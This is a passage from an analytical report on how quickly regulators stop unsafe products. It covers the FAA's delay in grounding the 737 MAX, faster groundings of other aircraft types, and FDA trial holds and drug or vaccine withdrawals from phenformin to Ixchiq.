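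Boeing had more evidence. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing's own four-second assumption because it ignored the effect of many alarms going off at once. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that the shock of such alarms makes it harder for a pilot to analyse a crisis quickly.

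Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had once reached the same figure, 1 in 100, for a different fault. He asked several FAA pilots for estimates, which varied wildly, and settled on an average. He said the process "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

After the crashes, Congress ordered the National Academies to review TARAM, the FAA's risk assessment method. The reviewers found that TARAM had no apparent way to properly assess how reliable crews are, and that FAA officials worked from single best estimates without fully considering the uncertainty. They also learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA refused to discuss its December 2018 analysis with them.

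Uncertainty matters here even if only the average counts, because the average can differ from the most likely value. Suppose an analyst had thought there was an 80% chance that 1 crew in 100 would fail and a 20% chance that 1 in 10 would. The average failure rate would be 2.8%, which would nearly triple the FAA's projection.

### December to March

A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December, and the MAX kept flying. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, later told congressional staff that he wasn't familiar with the details, but he confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait. He said that "pilots are part of the system" and that the agency relied on them to do certain things.

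During the same weeks, the FAA was learning how incomplete Boeing's testing had been. On 17 December, Boeing told the agency that it had finished part of its safety assessment before making MCAS more powerful in 2016 and had not repeated that part afterwards. Boeing maintained that this broke no rules. The FAA's office overseeing Boeing began its first detailed review of MCAS in January, and its draft report of 8 February also found no violations. The House committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft could comply with them and still be unsafe.

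On 14 February Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387, so more passengers were exposed to the fault each month. Boeing had predicted that the fix would take six weeks. That period had long passed by the start of March, when the company and the FAA were still discussing how much training pilots would need for the revised software. They had planned simulator tests for 13 March.

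### 10 to 13 March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on Sunday, 10 March. Ground stations had picked up the aircraft's automatic broadcasts of its altitude and speed, but the data were incomplete.

On Monday the FAA told foreign regulators that outside reports were comparing the two accidents, but that it had no data on which "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". It received more tracking data that day, this time from satellites, and analysts worked on it until the early hours of Wednesday.

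By Tuesday, 12 March, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX, and airlines in several other countries had stopped flying it. At 6:10 that evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting Administrator, said that the agency's review of airline and pilot data gave it "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify a grounding either. But thousands of uneventful flights were weak evidence against a fault that appeared only when a sensor failed.

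The FAA later told FlightGlobal that it had completed another TARAM analysis on 12 March, and that this one supported a grounding. The FAA may have finished it after Elwell spoke. If not, he had at least some basis for grounding the aircraft when he said he had none.

On Wednesday morning Boeing officials and their accident investigator in Ethiopia held an urgent call with Bahrami. They showed him the tracks of the two flights laid over each other, which were plainly similar. They also told him searchers had found a flap actuator, the part that moves a wing flap, in the retracted position. MCAS operates only with the flaps retracted, so it could have activated on flight 302. Bahrami recalled walking to Elwell's office and telling him, "we need to ground the fleet".

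The FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m., less than 21 hours after Elwell's statement and before investigators had read the flight recorders. US airlines had 74 of the aircraft. The FAA was much criticised for acting later than other regulators, but the delay caused no deaths because no MAX crashed between the second accident on 10 March and the grounding on 13 March. The decision to keep the MAX flying during the four months between the two crashes did far more harm.

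### What the FAA waited for

Dickson told the House committee in December 2019, in the agency's defense, that the FAA was data-driven, that it considered no number of accidents acceptable, and that it hadn't really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The last claim is hard to accept for November 2018, when the FAA issued its directive. Dickson later acknowledged in written answers that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. By the time of the directive, it had also decided that a permanent fix required a design change.

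Boeing made a better argument to FlightGlobal. It said the directive, its own bulletin and the timetable for the software fix were all consistent with the FAA's analysis and established process. If only 1 crew in 100 would fail, that is a reasonable defence of leaving the aircraft in service for a few months. The defence doesn't hold if that figure was a guess, and the FAA has never shown that it was more than that.

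The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, argues that the FAA let passengers fly on an aircraft it knew to be defective, despite having predicted 15 crashes. The report overstates its case by treating a 30-year projection as a measure of the danger over a single winter. Its objection to the crew assumption is stronger, although the FAA apparently didn't know about the simulator test the report cites in support.

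In November the FAA applied the threshold for an airworthiness directive, and one crash and one narrow escape were enough to meet it. In the rule p × h > c, the probability of a real defect, p, was close to 1, but the harm per week, h, was uncertain because it depended on how many crews would fail. To ground the fleet, the FAA in effect wanted evidence that pilots would fail even after it had told them what to do.

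That evidence could come from a second crash or from simulator trials with ordinary airline crews who didn't know what was coming. The FAA and Boeing tested airline crews in simulators only after the grounding, while evaluating the redesigned system.

After the second crash, in March 2019, the FAA needed less proof of the cause to ground the 737 MAX. The two planes had followed similar flight paths, and a flap on the second was retracted, which suggested that MCAS was involved but didn't show that it had activated. This plausible link was enough because, if it was real, the November instructions had failed to prevent a second disaster. Foreign regulators had already acted on less evidence, because two crashes of a new model within five months were unlikely if the design was sound.

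### The return to service

On 1 April 2019 the FAA expected Boeing's finished software within weeks, but in June it found another risk that Boeing had to address. Further review found a very unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabilizer, and wiring that ran too close together to meet the safety rules. Boeing and the FAA completed certification flights on 1 July 2020, and in September regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union finished evaluating the pilot training. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 616 days after it began. Its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

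The FAA required four changes, listed in its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Airlines had to install new flight-control software and a working alert for sensor disagreement, adopt revised emergency procedures, and reroute the stabilizer wiring. They also had to test each aircraft's sensors and make a readiness flight before carrying passengers again. US airline pilots had to complete special training on the MAX.

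The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and prevents MCAS from acting if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it must leave the pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column alone. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure, so it mattered much less whether 1 crew in 100 or 1 in 10 would react in time.

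## What led the FAA to ground other aircraft within days?

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash, and only after a second one. It grounded four other aircraft types much sooner, although nobody had died in two of those cases. In November 2025 its European counterpart ordered urgent changes to thousands of Airbus jets.

### DC-10, 1979

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, a three-engine jet made by McDonnell Douglas, lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The pylon that held the engine to the wing came off too, and the separation cut hydraulic lines and electrical power. Some of the left wing's slats, the movable edges that help a wing fly slowly, then retracted, and the stall warning failed. The crew slowed down, as pilots normally do after losing an engine, and the left wing stalled. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

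Two days later investigators found a broken bolt from the pylon. *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus, 2023), an FAA history, recounts what followed almost hour by hour. On 28 May the FAA told US airlines to inspect their DC-10s by midnight or stop flying them. The inspections revealed loose fasteners and other defects, so the next day the FAA grounded all 138 US DC-10s until airlines had checked them more thoroughly. The airlines did so quickly and resumed flying.

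By 2 June the NTSB had linked the cracks in some pylons to a maintenance shortcut. Some mechanics were using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together, although the manufacturer recommended removing the engine first. On 4 June the FAA ordered airlines to reinspect aircraft whose pylons they had removed and reinstalled.

Meanwhile the Airline Passengers Association, a company that sold flight insurance and memberships, had asked a court to ground the DC-10. Judge Aubrey Robinson ordered the grounding on 5 June. He reasoned that passengers risked irreparable harm while "all the airlines lose is money", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. That evening he put the order on hold until a hearing the next day.

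Within hours the FAA confirmed cracks in two more American Airlines DC-10s. Both planes had passed the first inspections, and a forklift didn't seem to have caused the cracks. Early on 6 June, 12 days after the crash, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate. He said the new cracks had convinced him that there was "a sufficient likelihood of risk".

In the order, reprinted in the NTSB's *Loss of engine and stall on takeoff* (1979), the FAA found only that the DC-10 "may not" meet the certification standards. But inspecting an aircraft was no longer enough to return it to service, because the FAA first had to find that the design itself met the standards.

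Bond's evidence was partly wrong. Judge Robb (1981), in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*, noted that the FAA first thought maintenance hadn't caused the latest cracks, then reviewed the maintenance reports and concluded that it had. Bond still had a good reason to suspend the type, because mechanics had missed the cracks in the first inspections, and those inspections had allowed the aircraft to keep flying.

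According to the NTSB's final report, American's forklift method saved about 200 working hours per aircraft and reduced the number of lines and wires to disconnect from 79 to 27. But mechanics had to position more than 13,000 pounds of engine and pylon very precisely, and a small vertical error could drive the pylon into a wing fitting and crack the pylon. On the aircraft that crashed, this damage began as a crack about 10 inches long, which metal fatigue then extended to about 13 inches.

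The NTSB counted nine DC-10s with such cracks, including the one that crashed, all belonging to American or Continental Airlines. Continental had damaged two of its aircraft in this way in December 1978 and February 1979, and returned them to service after repairs. The NTSB blamed the airlines, the manufacturer and the FAA for failing to share what they knew about such incidents. The FAA's 12-day response is less impressive if the damage in December counts as the first warning, because that came 157 days before the crash.

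The FAA found that the design met the standards in the areas it had investigated, and lifted the suspension on 13 July, after 37 days. It required repeated pylon inspections and a better stall warning, and barred airlines from installing an engine and pylon as one unit.

McDonnell Douglas had appealed to the NTSB on 15 June. Kraus writes that board members halted the hearing on its first day, 2 July. But *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reported on 12 July that the judge had ruled in favour of lifting the suspension. Either way, the appeal didn't get the aircraft flying any sooner.

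European regulators allowed their countries' DC-10s back into service from 19 June under a special inspection programme, but the FAA kept foreign DC-10s out of US service until July. A US appeals court later held the FAA's ban unlawful because a treaty required the United States to recognise other countries' airworthiness certificates that met minimum international standards.

### Boeing 787, 2013

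On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787, then Boeing's newest airliner, while it was parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787's battery failed during a flight in Japan, and the All Nippon Airways crew made an emergency landing. Nobody died in either incident, but the FAA grounded the 787 on the day of the second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2013).

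The FAA did not know why two batteries had failed, but the failure rate alone was alarming. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such failures in that time would have been at most about 1 in 20,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong, whatever the cause of the failures.

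The FAA's order directly affected only six aircraft, all belonging to United Airlines. All Nippon had already parked its 17 and Japan Airlines its seven, according to Scientific American's *Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Could Turn Boeing Dreamliner into a Nightmare*. Other regulators followed the FAA, and all 50 of the 787s then in service were grounded.

To fly again, US operators had to show the FAA that the batteries were safe. Boeing couldn't say for certain why they had failed, so it redesigned the installation to limit the damage if one failed again. It added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure with a vent to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA allowed modified aircraft to fly from 26 April, 100 days after the grounding.

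### Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024

The MAX 9 is a longer version of the 737 MAX. Some MAX 9s have a panel, called a door plug, in place of an unused emergency exit. On 5 January 2024, a plug blew out of the side of a ten-week-old Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The pilots landed safely, and nobody was seriously injured.

The FAA grounded the MAX 9s with door plugs the next day. In *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), the agency said that losing a plug could injure people on board or make the aircraft uncontrollable. The order covered 171 aircraft worldwide, and the FAA estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours, according to AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s*.

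Alaska had voluntarily parked its 65 MAX 9s, but on 6 January it cleared 18 to fly because mechanics had recently inspected their door plugs during heavy maintenance, as Flightradar24 recounts. The FAA soon grounded those too, because it wanted every aircraft to pass an FAA-approved inspection and hadn't yet approved one.

Boeing proposed an inspection method on 8 January, then revised it after receiving feedback. The FAA also wanted results from a first group of 40 aircraft before it cleared the rest. It approved the final instructions on 24 January. The inspection itself took less than a working day, and Alaska resumed MAX 9 flights on 26 January, 20 days after the order.

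### MD-11, 2025

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine and pylon during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. When the NTSB published its initial report, the death toll was 14, including 11 people on the ground. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10.

*Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025) reports that both companies parked their MD-11s before the FAA acted. Boeing, which took over the plane's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, recommended a grounding. The FAA ordered one on 8 November, four days after the crash.

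The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (2025) described the cause as "currently under investigation" but found the unsafe condition likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. That finding is hard to justify strictly, because a maintenance mistake on one aircraft might have caused the separation. According to Broderick in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*, the practical reason for the order was to give investigators time to look for plausible problems without risking a second crash.

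The NTSB's first results supported the FAA's judgement. Within weeks it reported fatigue cracks in the part that attached the rear of the left pylon to the wing, according to One Mile at a Time's *NTSB Finds Evidence Of Fatigue Cracks In Fatal UPS MD-11 Crash*. Fatigue builds up with use, so other old MD-11s could plausibly have had the same problem.

Ten days after the crash, the FAA extended the grounding to the DC-10 and its modernised version, the MD-10, because their pylons were similar. This added few working aircraft. According to ch-aviation, only seven DC-10s were active in the United States, four of them firefighting tankers.

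Each aircraft could return to service after passing an FAA-approved inspection and receiving any necessary repairs. UPS instead retired its MD-11s. In April 2026, Kentucky congressman McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the type permanently.

### Airbus A320 family, 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. Several people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus investigated and suspected a flight-control computer running a recent software version. The company concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data and, in the worst case, make the elevators move violently enough to damage the aircraft's structure.

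Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, 29 days after the incident. Airlines had until the end of the next day to install an unaffected computer or go back to the earlier software. After that, an unmodified aircraft couldn't carry passengers. The FAA issued a matching order.

The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the software change, which took two or three hours, and many airlines completed it overnight. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft had not been fixed.

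### What the fast cases share

| Aircraft | Event | Evidence in hand | Days to order | Scope | Return condition | Days to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Engine and pylon tore off; 273 deaths | Cracks in other pylons, some missed by earlier inspections | 12 | 138 US aircraft, plus foreign ones in US airspace | FAA finds that the design meets its standards | 37 |
| 787 | Two battery failures; no deaths | Two failed batteries, no known cause | 9 from the first failure, 0 from the second | Six US aircraft; 50 worldwide after other regulators followed | FAA accepts that the batteries are safe | 100 |
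| 737 MAX 9 | Door plug blew out; no deaths | One missing plug | 1 | 171 | Approved inspection and any repairs | 20 |
| MD-11 | Engine and pylon tore off; at least 14 deaths | Detached engine, no known cause | 4 | All MD-11s, then DC-10s and MD-10s | Approved inspection and any repairs | UPS retired its fleet |
| A320 family | Uncommanded nose-down movement; no deaths | One incident and a suspected computer fault | 29 | About 6,000 | Earlier software or another computer | Mostly under 3 |

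Perhaps regulators act quickly when they have visible physical evidence, a limited set of aircraft to ground, and an inspection or fix ready to apply.

Physical evidence seems to speed up grounding orders. Investigators could see a missing door plug or a detached engine at once, but corrupted data in the A320 left no broken part to find. Airbus had to work out what had happened, and the A320 order took the longest.

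Having a limited set of aircraft to ground does little to explain why the FAA acted within days. Regulators can nearly always list the aircraft of a given type, and the FAA could have listed the 737 MAXs just as easily in November 2018, when it did not ground them.

The FAA was willing to ground aircraft without a ready inspection or fix, most clearly in the case of the 787. It grounded the 787 within hours of the second battery failure, although nobody knew how to make the batteries safe. Its order required "modification of the battery system, or other actions" by a method that the FAA would approve later. A columnist at the trade publication AIN agreed that the grounding was necessary but called this wording "a marvel of government gobbledygook", and argued that the FAA should have acted against the type certificate instead. The MAX 9 and MD-11 orders also called for inspections that the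 FAA hadn't yet approved. A ready fix was clearly important, however, in getting the A320s back into service.

The 787 order was also easier to issue because it stopped only six US aircraft, and the two Japanese airlines had already parked theirs. UPS and FedEx had also parked their MD-11s before the FAA acted. In 1979, by contrast, the FAA faced a large working fleet and a hostile manufacturer, and it tried three rounds of inspections before suspending the aircraft. The manufacturer called the suspension "an extreme and unwarranted act", according to The Air Current. The A320 order covered far more aircraft, but most lost only a few hours of flying.

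The FAA probably also acted quickly because it couldn't rely on pilots to deal with these failures. In November 2018 it had told 737 MAX crews to follow a checklist, but no checklist can prevent an engine from separating from a wing. After the DC-10 crash, some pilots recovered from the same failure in a simulator, but they knew to expect it. Pilots who testified to the NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect the Chicago crew to do the same.

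All five cases were fairly quick, so they can't show on their own what makes a regulator act. The FAA was slower to act on an earlier DC-10 failure. In June 1972 a badly latched cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 after it left Detroit. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely. The FAA had physical evidence and NTSB recommendations for a fix, and few DC-10s were in service, yet it issued no directive and left McDonnell Douglas to recommend changes to airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people. The FAA issued a directive three days later, and the next month its head promised to issue one whenever an unsafe condition required a design change.

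The FAA also chose not to ground the 737-900ER in January 2024, although it has the same door plug as the MAX 9. Some airlines had found problems with its bolts, ch-aviation reported, but the FAA only encouraged operators to inspect the plugs. The 737-900ER had flown more than 11 million hours without a plug causing trouble. Every pressurised flight tests a door plug, so this record was much better evidence than the uneventful flights the FAA had cited to defend the 737 MAX in March 2019.

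## How quickly can the FDA stop a trial or a medicine?

The FDA can stop a drug trial in a day, but getting an approved medicine off the market has taken from weeks to years. Three patients died, apparently of liver failure, after receiving gene therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics. On 18 July 2025 the FDA put the company's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, on hold. The same day it asked, but did not order, Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, an approved treatment that uses the same virus as the trial therapies to carry a gene into the body. Sarepta refused.

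### Stopping a trial

Clinical holds, the orders that delay or stop a trial, are routine. The FDA issued 747 in 2022, up from an average of 664 a year between 2017 and 2021, according to figures the Wall Street Journal obtained from the agency (reproduced in Awesome Capital, 2024). Holds rose by 66% from 2014 to 2021 while applications to run trials rose by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%.

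The agency's drug centre alone issued 380 holds in fiscal 2022, its highest total in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. Many holds fall on trials that are already running, so comparing that total with the about 1,500 new applications the centre receives each year would overstate the share it stops. An FDA study of cancer treatments, also described by Awesome Capital, is a better guide. Of 956 products whose makers applied between 2014 and 2017, the agency put 75 on hold, or about 8%.

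The FDA imposed two-thirds of those 75 holds before the first trial in people began. It usually had questions about safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising it, or who could take part. No patient had taken the drug, so nobody lost a treatment that was working. In the rule p × h > c, the loss from suspension, c, is mostly the company's time, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough to justify a hold.

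Some holds have little to do with danger. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) lists product quality and the difficulty of measuring a benefit, particularly in children, among the common triggers. The FDA can also hold a trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

The length of holds is harder to establish, because the FDA generally keeps holds confidential and outsiders learn of them from the companies. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* gives the example of a bluebird bio sickle-cell treatment that spent a year on hold. The FDA has only 30 days to reply, so companies presumably spend most of a long hold gathering the data they need.

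The FDA can also act on animal findings alone, as it did with tanezumab, Pfizer's experimental antibody for chronic pain. In December 2012 it restricted trials of tanezumab and similar drugs after they caused changes in the sympathetic nervous system of adult animals. This system controls involuntary functions such as heart rate. The FDA lifted the restriction in March 2015, after about 27 months, once Pfizer had run more animal studies.

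Pfizer gave up on tanezumab in 2021, but not because of the animal finding. FDA advisers had voted 19 to 1 that the proposed safeguards wouldn't make the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Their main worry was joint damage in patients, which had already led the FDA to stop trials in 2010. The 2012 restriction therefore looks like a false alarm that delayed the drug's development by more than two years, though nobody could have known that without the extra studies.

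### Phenformin, 1977

Once a medicine is on sale, patients depend on it and the FDA has to justify taking it away. The government has only once used its power to suspend a drug's approval immediately as an "imminent hazard". The drug was phenformin, which lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who didn't need insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it.

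The danger was well known by 1977. Norway and Canada had ended sales, several large US hospitals had stopped using the drug in their diabetes clinics, and in October 1976 the FDA's advisers had unanimously recommended its removal. On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for an immediate suspension. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings two weeks later. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, ordered the suspension on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

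Califano's evidence was a set of very rough estimates, which Judge Corcoran set out in *Forsham v. Califano*. The FDA estimated that phenformin killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 users each year, or between four and 60 people a month. (Both rates imply somewhat under 400,000 users.) It expected ordinary proceedings to take another six to 12 months, during which between 10 and 700 people might die.

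Narrowing the range of estimated deaths could have taken months. Califano didn't wait, because even the low estimate meant deaths that most patients could avoid by changing treatment. The FDA put phenformin's death rate at five to 80 times that of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when doctors use them properly. The manufacturers argued that new warnings, added in January 1977, would reduce deaths, but Califano replied that warnings wouldn't reduce use fast enough.

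The doctors and patients who sued reasonably asked how there could be an emergency when much of the data was old. The judge answered that the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only when it re-examined the data after a public hearing in May. He admitted that the harm to patients who would lose the drug "causes us the greatest concern", but thought the possible deaths mattered more.

Califano also allowed 90 days for the market to wind down so that patients could switch treatments. At the FDA's estimated rate, phenformin would have killed between 12 and 180 people in that time if doctors had kept prescribing it as before, though they probably didn't. The "immediate" suspension was slow by aviation standards but much faster than the ordinary withdrawal, which the FDA completed in November 1978, about 18 months after starting it.

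### Makena, 2019 to 2023

The ordinary procedure can take a long time when the company fights it, as happened with Makena, a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 under its accelerated pathway, which allows a drug onto the market on preliminary evidence of benefit if the company then runs a trial to confirm that benefit. That trial, in about 1,700 women, failed in March 2019. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of the women who received Makena and 11.5% of those who received a placebo.

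The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, according to The Hospitalist. It argued that Makena might still help American women at high risk, because most of the women in the failed trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the original US trial. Outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.

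The FDA made its final decision on Makena in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023). The decision took effect the same day, ending approval of Makena and its generic copies. Almost all of the delay therefore came before the decision, whereas with phenformin nearly half of the time between the petition and the end of general sales came after the agency had decided.

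Makena kept its approval for four years after failing the confirmatory trial on which that approval depended. The case wasn't an emergency, because nobody had shown that the drug killed patients. The harm from each week of delay was mostly the cost and discomfort of an injection that didn't seem to work. Congress simplified the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, but according to an analysis published by JD Supra, a legal news site, most companies will probably still have an adequate chance to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

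### Elevidys, 2025

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. A single infusion delivers a gene for a shortened form of the muscle protein patients lack. Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and its maker, Sarepta, stopped supplying the drug for such patients in June 2025. The third patient to die was a 51-year-old in a trial of a related therapy.

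The dispute over the FDA's 18 July request for a complete halt was therefore about boys who could still walk. Sarepta said it saw no new safety problem among them. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*, the company called the request "informal" and complained that it had learned of the request when the public did.

WBUR (2025) explains that the FDA usually makes informal requests because forcing a drug off the market can take months or even years. A contested withdrawal like Makena's can take that long, but the FDA can immediately suspend the licence of a biologic such as Elevidys. It suspended a vaccine's licence five weeks after its request about Elevidys. Perhaps officials doubted that three deaths, none of them in a boy who could walk, would support a suspension that also covered boys who could.

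Sarepta still agreed to the FDA's request on 21 July, citing its need for a good relationship with the agency, and ended shipments at the close of business the next day, as BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported. A company with other products awaiting approval can't easily defy the FDA for long, even without an order.

The halt for boys who could walk lasted six days. On 28 July the FDA said that shipments for them could resume, because it had concluded that Elevidys didn't cause the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the decision hard to follow scientifically, since the agency didn't address the three deaths that had prompted its request. This is a good objection, because if those deaths justified stopping treatment for every patient, finding that a fourth death had another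 cause was no reason to resume it.

In November the FDA (2025) ended the approval for patients who can't walk and added its most prominent type of warning for everyone else. It also ordered a study that will follow 200 patients for at least a year. The approval it ended was accelerated, while boys who can walk had a full approval, which the FDA kept. However, both boys who died were unable to walk, so the difference in risk alone may explain the FDA's decision.

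The restriction still stood in August 2026. To have it lifted, Sarepta is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, protects the liver. Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Announces Approval to Begin ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2025) describes a group of about 25 patients who can't walk, and Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects 12-week results from all of them in early 2027. A group this small can't show that deaths have become rare, because the true death rate could be as high as 11% even if all 25 survive, so the FDA will have to rely on milder signs of liver injury.

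### Ixchiq, 2025

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. When the FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2023, the label already warned that it might cause an illness like chikungunya.

On 9 May 2025 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over while they investigated serious reactions. The FDA lifted the pause on 6 August and approved a narrower label with stronger warnings. Sixteen days later it suspended the licence for everybody.

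In between, four more reports of serious illness had arrived, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *As Chikungunya Spreads Worldwide, FDA Halts Use of U.S.-Approved Vaccine Ixchiq* (2025). All four came from outside the United States, and three were about people aged 70 or older. The FDA (2025) counted 21 hospitalisations and three deaths in total. It attributed one death, from inflammation of the brain, directly to the vaccine because tests had found the vaccine strain in the patient's spinal fluid. This was much stronger evidence of cause than regulators usually have for a rare side effect.

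The four new reports added little to what the FDA knew on 6 August, when it decided that a new label was enough. Vinay Prasad, who ran the biologics centre, left at the end of July and returned a few days after the pause ended. A different judgement of the same risk may have influenced the FDA's later decision as much as the new cases did.

Two other facts supported the suspension better than the number of reports did. The FDA noted that no trial had yet confirmed that Ixchiq prevented disease, so its benefit was uncertain too. US travellers could also take the only other chikungunya vaccine on the market, which contains no live virus, according to Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025). With a substitute available, suspending Ixchiq did little harm in the United States, though it would have done more in a country during an outbreak.

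Valneva, the manufacturer, responded formally to the suspension and waited. In January 2026 it learned that the FDA had also put its application to test the vaccine on hold because of one new case abroad. The patient was a younger adult who had received three vaccines together, and Valneva (2026) said a link to Ixchiq was plausible but unproven. The company gave up its US licence, and the FDA revoked it on 29 January.

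The revocation also ended Valneva's obligations to the FDA to study the vaccine further. The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026) lists these obligations, which included a randomised trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people to measure how often severe reactions occur. Valneva said it still meant to carry out its planned studies, subject to talks with regulators, but the FDA can no longer require them. The suspension, which began partly because the vaccine's benefits and risks were uncertain, has therefore made it less likely that anyone will measure them.

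Britain revoked its own authorisation of Valneva's vaccine in October 2026. Valneva said that the decision was based on data already known, and that the vaccine was still authorised in the European Union, Canada and Brazil.

### Emergency authorizations

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA allowed many products onto the market under emergency use authorizations. It ended or narrowed several of these authorizations within weeks of a problem appearing.

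On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. On 24 April it warned that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms. On 5 June the organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not saved lives. After 28 days, 25.7% of patients given the drug had died, against 23.5% of those given only usual care. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after the announcement. Hydroxychloroquine kept its full approval for malaria and lupus, because the new evidence was not about whether it worked for those diseases.

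The FDA restricted two COVID-19 antibody treatments without waiting for results from patients. These drugs attach to the virus, so a mutation can make them useless. Researchers test this by mixing the antibody with the new variant, or with a harmless virus carrying the same surface protein, and measuring how much of the virus still infects cells. The World Health Organization named the omicron variant on 26 November 2021, and laboratories soon found that two of the main antibody treatments, from Regeneron and Eli Lilly, barely affected it. On 24 January 2022 the FDA limited both to patients likely to have a variant that the drugs could still neutralise. By then omicron accounted for more than 99% of US cases, so almost nobody qualified.

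Florida had opened clinics to provide these treatments, and its governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that the FDA had no clinical data. He was right, but a trial would have taken months, during which doctors would have given patients infusions that almost certainly did nothing. Other treatments were available, though scarce. The FDA could also easily reverse its decision. In June 2021 the government had paused distribution of Lilly's combination because of earlier variants, and it resumed distribution within months, once delta, which the drug could neutralise, had displaced them.

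Laboratory results are less conclusive when a drug has lost only part of its strength. In April 2022 the FDA ended the use of another antibody, sotrovimab, because it was unlikely to work at the authorised dose against the BA.2 form of omicron. Britain kept using it. Later that year, Zheng and colleagues analysed English health records and found that patients given sotrovimab had roughly half the risk of severe illness of those given the antiviral pill molnupiravir, even while BA.2 was dominant. Doctors didn't assign the two drugs at random, so the comparison could be misleading. Still, it suggests that the FDA may have withdrawn a useful drug.

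### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain together with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One of the women had died, and the six cases amounted to about one for every 1.1 million doses.

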